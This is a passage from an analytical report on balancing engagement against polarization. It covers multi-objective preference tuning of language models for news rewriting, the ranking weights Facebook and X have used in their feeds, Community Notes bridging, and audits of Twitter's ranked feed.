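To test whether the weights work, Cheng and colleagues trained nine versions of the two-goal model, with polarization weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and had Gemini score the articles each version wrote. In a straight-line fit, engagement falls by 1.42 points and polarization by 0.76 points for each full unit of polarization weight, so raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers engagement by about 1.1 points and polarization by about 0.6.

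This way of reducing polarization gives up a lot of engagement, almost 1.9 points for each point of polarization removed. By Gemini's scores, switching from the engagement-only model to the two-goal model with equal weights gave up only 0.46 points of engagement per point removed. The frontier may be steeper further along, as in the earlier example of the five story versions. Another possible explanation comes from the training data.

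### Whether the training pairs separate the two goals

The engagement and polarization comparisons use the same two rewrites of each article. On average, GPT-4o-mini rated the more engaging rewrite 2.80 points more polarizing than the other. For many articles, then, the two comparisons must contain the same texts with the preference labels swapped, and "less polarizing" may in practice have meant "duller".

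If the labels were swapped every time, the low-polarization reward would be the engagement reward with its sign reversed. The weighted sum would become

w_E × r_E − w_P × r_E = (w_E − w_P) × r_E.

The polarization weight would then control how strongly training favors engagement. In the worked example, every pair would fall in the top row of the table, where the push is weak, and the pairs would include no text that was both lively and calm. At equal weights the two rewards would cancel, and the best solution would be the reference model. That model had already learned from the more engaging rewrites, so it alone could account for much of the gain in engagement.

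This is an inference from how the researchers built the data, and they did not test it. The trade-off from changing the weight fits it well. GPT-4o-mini's two rewrites differ by 5.89 points of engagement and 2.80 of polarization, or 2.1 points of engagement per point of polarization, close to the 1.9 for the weights. The human ratings fit less well, because people found the two-goal articles less divisive than the engagement-only ones but no duller. Some pairs must also have had a winner on both goals, or the raters may have missed a small loss of liveliness.

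Scoring the reference model's own articles would help show how much the final stage of training added. If their scores matched those of the two-goal articles, that stage would have added little. A better training set would pair rewrites that are equally engaging but differ in polarization. To build it, researchers could have GPT-4o-mini write a dozen versions of each article, then select pairs with matching engagement scores.

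### Changing the reference model

Cheng and colleagues also changed the starting point by fine-tuning a new reference model on the less polarizing rewrites, and they added engagement as the secondary goal. By Gemini's scores, the resulting articles were 0.78 points less polarizing than the originals, and the change in engagement (−0.05) was indistinguishable from zero. A model tuned only for low polarization reduced polarization by 3.29 points but also reduced engagement by 3.24.

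The two-goal models are the better evidence that the newspaper's original wording could be improved on one goal without hurting the other. The model with the engaging reference gained engagement but became more divisive, so it only traded one goal for the other. With the calmer reference, polarization fell with no measurable loss of engagement. The median article gained a point of engagement and lost two points of polarization, but some articles did badly enough to make both averages worse than that. An editor who kept the original whenever a rewrite scored worse could get better results than the averages.

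Gemini's scores depend on which versions it rates together. The originals averaged 5.37 for engagement when rated alongside two versions written to be engaging. In the test with the calmer reference model, where one of the other two versions was deliberately mild, originals from the same pool averaged 6.81. This 1.4-point difference, caused by the change in the accompanying versions, is larger than the effect of moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9.

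### Training on real articles with a chosen slant

To check that the method does not depend on GPT-4o-mini's writing, Cheng and colleagues also used AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They found 5,656 events covered by all three and used the articles' opening paragraphs. The input was an article from one side, and the target answer was a more engaging article from the opposite side. The engagement-only model raised engagement by 2.09 points and polarization by 1.18, while the two-goal model raised them by 1.85 and 0.29.

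These are the most favourable of the Gemini results with an engaging reference model, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The model learned to produce a right-leaning article when given a left-leaning one, and vice versa. If it turned an angry liberal report into an equally angry conservative one, the polarization score would not change, even though the publisher's editorial stance would have reversed. A separate score for the direction of slant would detect the reversal.

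Here too, the polarization labels exactly reverse the engagement labels. The engagement pairs rank the article from the opposite side above the centrist one, and the polarization pairs rank it below. Using real articles avoids the concern about synthetic text, but the two goals are even harder to separate than before.

Another test tried to produce text with a chosen political slant. The reference model learned to rewrite centrist reports like left-leaning coverage, and the two tuning goals were preferences for left-leaning and for right-leaning text. Tuning only towards the left raised the text's leftward slant, as scored by Gemini, by 1.29 points, while weighting both preferences equally raised it by only 0.16. Cheng and colleagues argue that other weights could produce any level of slant in between.

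That is plausible, since the goals here are opposites and a single strength setting is enough. However, the formula implies that equal weights should cancel and return the reference model, so the 0.16 may show how far fine-tuning alone had moved the text. Engagement also rose, by 1.50 points for the left-leaning model and 0.62 for the balanced one, although engagement was not a goal for either. Partisan outlets may write livelier openings than news agencies, whatever their politics, and a model that copies their slant would also copy their style.

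### Merging models

Training a new model for every balance between goals is slow, but model merging requires only one model per goal. According to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), the 2023 method Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of these models, so a user can change the balance without further training. A publisher could train one model for engagement and another for low polarization, then average them with weights of 70% and 30%. Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with other methods, including this kind of averaging, and MODPO did at least as well.

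A single average applies the same balance to every text. *Evolutionary Soups* instead varies the mixture by context and by layer of the network, so a report on a budget vote and a film review could get different mixtures. But merging doesn't solve the problem with the training pairs. If the calm model has learned to be dull, mixing in more of it will make the text duller.

### When a weighted sum fails

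A weighted sum cannot distinguish between texts with the same total. With equal weights, a text that scores 8 for engagement and 2 for calmness ties with one that scores 5 on both, although a publisher who wants balance would prefer the second. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes this ambiguity and a more serious problem. If the frontier of available texts bends inwards, only the texts at its two ends can get the highest total, whatever the weights. A similar problem kept Version E in the earlier table from being selected.

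One remedy is Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each option falls short of the best available value on each goal and multiplies each shortfall by that goal's weight. It then selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Among the five versions, the best values are 9 for engagement and 4 for polarization. With a weight of 0.3 on engagement and 0.7 on polarization, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.63 for version E, 0.70 for B and 0.90 for C. The rule therefore selects E, which no weighted sum could do.

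The problem is less severe for a language model, which can mix texts just as an outlet can mix versions B and C. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that if training penalizes moving away from the reference model, varying the weights can in theory reach every point on the frontier. The proof defines the frontier with that penalty included in each goal, and it assumes that training finds the exact optimum. A small model tuned on a few thousand pairs may miss parts of the frontier.

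Even when every balance is reachable, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to write a lively text, with rewards of 1 for engagement and 0 for calmness, or a calm text with the opposite rewards. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best model gives

P(lively text) = σ((2 × w_E − 1) / 0.1).

The model writes the lively text half the time at an engagement weight of 0.5, 88% of the time at 0.6, and 98% at 0.7. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 changes almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues estimate how quickly the results change with the weight, then choose weights that space the results evenly. The straight-line fit to the nine news models could hide this kind of jump, so a publisher should check the score at each weight before choosing one.

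### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weight may also be the wrong way to express what a publisher wants. Cheng and colleagues set out to make articles more engaging while keeping the newspaper's editorial stance, but their reward keeps rising as the text becomes less polarizing, so a model could increase it by making an article much blander than the original. The goal they describe is to maximise engagement under the constraint that polarization stays at or below a chosen level.

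One way to train for this is to maximise

engagement − λ × (polarization − limit)

and adjust λ along the way. Suppose the limit is 6, λ is 0.5 and the model's articles average 6.8. Polarization is 0.8 over the limit, so with a step size of 0.5 the penalty rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the average later falls below 6, λ falls too, but never below zero. The publisher chooses a level that editors can discuss, and the procedure finds the weight.

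Recent methods make this more practical. Simple versions can swing back and forth around the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a variant with a proof that the final model settles. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adapts DPO to constraints without a separate cost model. Its experiments used safety data and included Llama-3-8B, the same base model as the news study. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the limits during text generation and leaves the trained model unchanged, so an editor could set a stricter limit for election coverage than for sport.

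The original articles' average engagement score varied by 1.4 points depending on which texts appeared beside them. If the polarization score is similarly unstable, a fixed limit of 6 would be meaningless. Comparing each rewrite with its own original under the same conditions would be safer.

### Reinforcement learning with several rewards

DPO and MODPO learn from pairs that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new drafts during training, so it may come across a lively, calm text that neither of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites resembles. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several drafts for one prompt and scores each against the group:

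advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes drafts with positive advantages more likely. With several goals, developers usually add up the rewards before applying the formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a draft can earn one point for being engaging and another for being calm. If two drafts have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better draft now meets both goals. Normalising each reward separately and then adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so the model learns more from a draft that meets both goals. In tests on tool use, mathematics and code, this method improved results on the separate goals.

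Liu and colleagues also found that training tends to improve a model on the easier goal even when the harder one has a larger weight. To counter this, they give the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. If adding drama is easier than staying fair, a publisher could give the engagement reward only to drafts that are no more divisive than the original, which works much like a limit on polarization.

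Among other variants, *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales rewards so that one with a wider range does not dominate, and *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reduces the balancing of goals to a problem with an exact formula for its solution, so the method takes little enough computation to use on models with up to seven billion parameters. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses rewards that rise together or move in opposite directions, as engagement and low polarization do.

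Normalisation does not stop opposite rewards from cancelling out. For example, a group might contain two lively, divisive drafts and one dull, calm one. The normalised engagement rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the normalised rewards for calmness are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. With equal weights, they add up to zero for every draft, so the model learns nothing from the group. The model needs at least one draft that is both lively and calm, and a reward model that can identify it.

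## Platform records: how feed rankers weigh engagement against other goals

Companies were weighting competing goals in their feeds long before researchers used such weights to tune language models. Some of those choices have become public through leaked documents, published code and the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on. Unlike studies of existing text, these records cover what happened when a company changed a weight for millions of people.

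### The ranking formula

A typical ranker starts from a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X's does, and adds quality terms and demotions:

score = demotion × [w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + … + q × quality].

P(like) is the predicted chance of a like. Each post has a quality score that is the same for every reader. It might be a prediction of how informative a paid rater would find the post. The demotion is 1 for most posts and less than 1 for posts that the company wants fewer people to see but doesn't want to delete. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the full formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

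In this example with invented numbers, a reader could see either a neighbour's garden photo or a post attacking the mayor. A like counts as 1, and the penalty is 0.2 times a divisiveness score, which is 0.1 for the photo and 0.7 for the attack.

| | Garden photo | Attack on the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Score with a reply weight of 1 | **0.13** | 0.09 |
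| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.17 | **0.25** |
| Reply weight of 5, with the penalty | **0.15** | 0.11 |
| Reply weight of 10, with the penalty | 0.20 | **0.31** |

The attack ranks above the photo once the reply weight passes about 2.3. The penalty puts the photo back on top at a reply weight of 5 but is too small to do so at 10, so a company that raises the weight on replies may have to raise its penalties too.

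### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally produced content. He expected people to spend less time on the site and presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

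Facebook measured its success with a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30 points. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranker used similar numbers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked ranking documents, lists 15 to 30 points for a comment and 5 for a reshare as of January 2018.

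Facebook gave an "angry" reaction the same 5 points as a "love". Nieman Lab reports that the company treated an emoji as a sign of a stronger emotional impression than a like because choosing one took more effort. According to the television station KVIA, Facebook had also surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. That finding supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports the large gap between a comment and a like.

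The change worked for the business. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

Complaints about divisive content soon followed. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects"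 on politics and news, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame the ranker. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively may prefer to call its negativity a technical necessity. The data scientists' memos are stronger evidence because the data scientists worked for the company and could see its data. Surveys of users gave mixed results. Many people told Facebook that summer their feeds had become worse, yet one experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another, with 100,000 respondents, found no difference in general well-being. None of these surveys measured affective polarization. The documents support the claim that MSI rewarded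 divisive posts, but they don't show that it made readers more hostile.

### Facebook reduces the weights

Staff on Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality, traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI". This term raised a post's score if the ranker predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the term's role for political and health content after early tests in which false content spread less. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

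That condition meant that remedies were judged by MSI, the same metric suspected of causing the problem. Fewer angry comments would lower MSI even if just as many people came back the next day. To find out whether a remedy actually conflicted with the company's interests, Facebook needed to look at retention over months.

Facebook lowered the weights on reactions anyway, and by September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the original weighting had favoured provocative posts. According to a blog summary of their reporting, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero with no effect on engagement. If so, it could have removed that weight years earlier without losing engagement. In 2021, Facebook also stopped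 ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on them or share them. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of such signals outweighed the benefits.

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, rejected the broader accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone wrote, pointing out that some partisan divisions had grown for decades before Facebook existed. Stone is right about the long-term trend, but he didn't address the memos' narrower claim that the new weights had made political content on Facebook worse. Backstrom argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employs an integrity team. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and wanted to improve people's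 experience.

### X's published code and weights

Twitter released part of its ranking code in March 2023. Messing, who examined it within days, called it "highly redacted". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recount in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that an accompanying document still gave some weights. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 150 times as much.

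A second release in 2025 added Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to moderation, labelling and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code. The running system depended at 13 points on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, an outsider could see that Grok labelled posts but not how it chose the labels.

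X replaced this system in January 2026 and promised new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). In the new version, xAI claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", leaving the predictions to a neural network. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considered the new code less transparent than it seemed. A preference for one party's politicians is much harder to find inside a trained network than in a rule written into the code.

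The weights for the new system came out in August. In Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, describes the ranker as something "you can even run yourself outside the company". Social Media Today lists rounded values for the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight | Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | Block the author | −31 |
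| Reply, quote or share privately | 5 | Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Follow the author | 4 | Mute the author | −59 |
| Repost | 1 | Report the post | −234 |
| Like | 0.5 | | |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular reader will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. Many users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X gives rare actions large weights because their probabilities are tiny. If people reply to posts a tenth as often as they like them, a weight ten times as large gives replies and likes the same average influence. At that rate, the 2023 weights would have given replies 2.7 times the influence of likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.

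The negative weights can lower the scores of posts that provoke people. A 1% chance of a reply adds 0.05 to the score, and a 0.12% chance of "not interested" cancels it. But the ranker predicts these reactions separately for each reader. A Democrat who enjoys attacks on Republicans is unlikely to dismiss or report them, so the negative weights do little to reduce how many that reader sees. Divisive posts can therefore avoid the penalty when they are shown to readers who don't reject them.

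In August, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to an independent study of ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger) in X's feed. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw. X had therefore given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and he claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. His statement about the predictor is credible because it reflects badly on X, but the claimed drop came without published data. The boost also seems smaller than he described. By JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the predictor's usual weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. This moves friends' posts above strangers' provocations but does little for users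 with few mutual followers.

X has kept adjusting the formula. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, used Claude to read a release from after November 24. The weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, but the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty had fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its notes on the code, predicted replies no longer count for these posts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because one of its switches is not public. Another rule, still switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if its ratio of reposts to likes is unusually high, a pattern X calls "negativity".

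### Bridging-based ranking and Community Notes

A company can change what counts as a good reaction instead of subtracting a penalty from an engagement score. Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch) on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not.

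An average rating would favour whichever side had more raters. Community Notes instead models each rating as

predicted rating = m + r + n + (a × b).

Here m is the general level of ratings, r is how generous the rater is, n is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint, a is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and b is the note's position on the same scale. The product a × b raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The program learns these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone which party they support. It penalizes large values of n more heavily than large viewpoint values, so where it can, it attributes one-sided approval to shared viewpoint rather than helpfulness. X then selects notes with a high n.

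Suppose m is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (r = 0), and raters stand at either −1 or +1 on the viewpoint scale.

| | n | b | Rating from −1 | Rating from +1 | Average if 80% of raters are at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The two notes have the same average rating, but Note 2's average comes from a one-sided group of raters. With a threshold of 0.4 for n, X would show only Note 1.

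Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen because people with different viewpoints approved of them scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 similarly found that comments that drew a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that drew only one side.

However, an accurate note that embarrasses one side may never win enough support from that side to be shown. This drawback is tolerable for notes, because the post stays up without one and a note that only one side trusts would persuade few people on the other. It is more serious in a feed, where a low score takes away a post's audience. An accurate report on a party's corruption could lose readers because that party's supporters dislike it.

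The model's results also depend on which divide it finds. With a single viewpoint scale, raters on the political left and right could agree on a note that insults a religious minority, and it would count as bridging. More scales would help, but the program would need more ratings to estimate them. Organised groups could also try to pass as opponents by rating like them, then approve their own side's notes. Having to build up a record of such ratings first would slow this manipulation but not prevent it.

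Feeds lack the explicit ratings that make the formula work. Both sides may reply to a post because they are fighting over it, so a ranker that counted replies from both as approval would promote posts that cause fights. Likes are safer, but a ranker that rewarded likes from both sides might fill the feed with apolitical posts, such as pictures of dogs. One remedy is to compare political posts only with each other. A ranker that Stray and colleagues tested on live feeds did this by replacing political posts with other political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

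### Quality, surveys and retention

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that post quality is often negatively correlated with predicted engagement, especially for politics and health. Platforms still give quality substantial weight, and many participants believed this makes users more likely to stay. The public evidence includes three cases where early and later results point in opposite directions.

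| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as a goal (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen above a comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group of users | Views of posts were up about 0.4% after one month | The group was less active after two years |

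A launch test that measured only engagement for a week or two might have led YouTube to reject both its changes and Facebook to drop useful quality terms. A change that seems to sacrifice engagement after two weeks may therefore increase it after a year.

These cases come from executives' accounts and leaked documents, and companies have little reason to publicise quality measures that permanently lost them users. They also concern low-quality content in general. In the Facebook experiment, the largest effects came from the terms for clickbait and for pages full of ads. Such posts disappoint the people who click on them, so it makes sense that users gradually leave. A well-made attack on the other party may give its readers what they want, and removing it might not improve retention.

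Surveys could help companies tell the two apart. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already predicted users' answers to questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook used a model that predicted what people would dislike, trained on signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common, and "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but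 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link.

Effects on polarization were much harder to detect. Even large ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, which an ordinary product test would probably have missed.

### How creators adapt

All these tests compare readers who see different selections of the same posts, but a ranker can also change which posts people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking works as a selection environment because it rewards some messages, creators learn which ones spread, and the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. This could explain how an experiment might find little effect on individual readers even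 though the ranker had done serious damage.

Suppose half of a party's posts are negative, and the ranker shows each negative post three times as often as a positive one. Negative posts then make up 75% of what its followers see. In response, the party makes 80% of its posts negative, which raises the figure to 92%. If researchers give a few followers a neutral feed, those followers will see 80% negative posts, and the ranker will appear to add 12 points. If the feed had been neutral for everyone from the start, the party would have stayed at 50%, so the ranker's full effect is 42 points.

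The shift from 50% to 80%, which the Polish party reported to Facebook, is the most specific evidence for the argument, though it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Peretti described the same incentive at a publisher, writing that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Other creators seem to post what the ranker rewards without any political commitment. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

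X's published weights have made such learning easier. Within days of the August release, Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to reach more people was to get users to copy links. By late November, according to Mick, the code included a check for "copy link bait". The timing suggests creators had responded to the weight of 20, although X may have added the check as a precaution. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned about this kind of gaming when Twitter first released its code.

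None of this evidence has a control group. Poland held two national votes in 2019, and parties often become more negative before elections. A better test would compare creators whose audiences received a ranking change with creators whose audiences did not. Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before Stepanov proposed going further. Its records could show whether politicians there became less negative than those in similar countries, but no such comparison seems to be public. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to be more effective if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators' incentives would change. That is plausible, but some creators would also learn to fake whatever a bridging classifier rewards, such as compassion or personal stories.

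### How far to trust the records

The Facebook documents were never meant for the public, so the people who wrote them had less reason to protect the company's image. Gizmodo, which published some of them, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked them, chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to quote. Memos warning of harm were more likely to be copied and quoted than memos that found none. Staff also wrote many of the memos to win support for a proposal. The weights in the documents come from different years, and some describe the company's measure of success instead of the ranker, so they can't be combined into one formula for any given date.

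Published code has the opposite weakness, since the company decides what to release. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check the live system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even an exact match would not show which posts the trained network predicts people will reply to. Researchers could test this by running the ranker on pairs of posts that report the same event, one in mild language and the other in hostile language. They would also need real users' histories, because the predictions depend on them.

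The workshop report does not rely on a single company, but many of its claims are anonymous and lack numbers. It also states at the outset that there is "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement, a view that may have affected the choice of cases.

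## Audits and on-off experiments: what engagement-based feeds show and change

Published weights and leaked memos describe a ranker's design but don't show which posts a particular person sees. Outside researchers have therefore collected feeds from users' browsers and compared the ranked feed with a chronological one to see what the ranker amplifies. To find out whether the amplified posts affect users, researchers have to assign people to a feed at random and survey them later.

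### Angry tweets in the ranked feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker had chosen for each person, while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order, judging each author's emotions, reporting their own, and saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

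Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both feeds, so comparing the feeds mostly leaves out the effect of people's own choices. It may also leave out part of the ranker's influence, because people find accounts to follow in the ranked feed.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
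| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

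All of these differences are statistically significant. The ranked tweets made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, since companies test their rankers partly on whether users come back. GPT-4 also labelled the tweets for partisanship, hostility and the author's emotions, with similar results.

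The last two rows distinguish stated preferences from behaviour. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, but participants wanted its political tweets less than those in their chronological feed. For political tweets, the ranking seems to have favoured engagement over what users said they wanted.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey (56% Democrats, compared with 43%). They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can skip most of them. The study measured their feelings about the other side just after they read the tweets, and the effect may not last until the next day.

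### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

However, almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a Democrat would have seen fewer insults to Democrats but about as many to Republicans. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's, even though this feed was less hostile.

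The rule for breaking ties made a large difference. If a person said "yes" to fourteen tweets, for example, the simulation dropped four of them at random. When the researchers dropped hostile tweets first instead, hostile content became much rarer and the feed did not show people more from their own side. Both versions have the same total score for stated preference, so the random version could become less hostile without showing people fewer of the tweets they wanted.

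The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them from the engagement-based feed. A platform has many more, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that people would accept. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the results don't show how much time people would have spent on it.

### Accounts that gained and lost

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed the same feeds by account in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to find out who benefited from Twitter's ranker. Since most participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones of similar age, education, income and other characteristics.

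Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 of these 376 people's chronological feeds and in 179 of their ranked feeds. The ranked feeds showed the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec to 32 more people than the chronological feeds did, but showed the Associated Press to 40 fewer and *The New York Times* to 33 fewer. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The ranked feeds also overlapped more across party lines than the chronological ones did. We would expect less overlap if the ranker were separating people by party.

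To find out what the accounts that gained exposure had in common, Efstratiou and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label tweets as political or not, and as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict. In a regression on 2,667 accounts, those that posted more agitating tweets gained exposure, while those that posted more political tweets lost it. This suggests that the ranker promoted conflict rather than politics, although the two are correlated (0.61). Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted reached about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than other accounts.

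Once the regression included these factors, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts may have gained because of how they behaved and because Musk noticed them. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones.

But left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones in the same regression, so these factors do not explain the whole gap between left and right. Musk's attention is also questionable as an alternative explanation to political favouritism, because he interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts when about 48 would be expected by chance. His replies may have raised an account's visibility, or the ranker may have shown him accounts that were already rising. Efstratiou and colleagues also cite an older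 experiment by Twitter staff and academics, with about two million users, which found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Musk's attention cannot explain that result, because it dates from before he owned the company.

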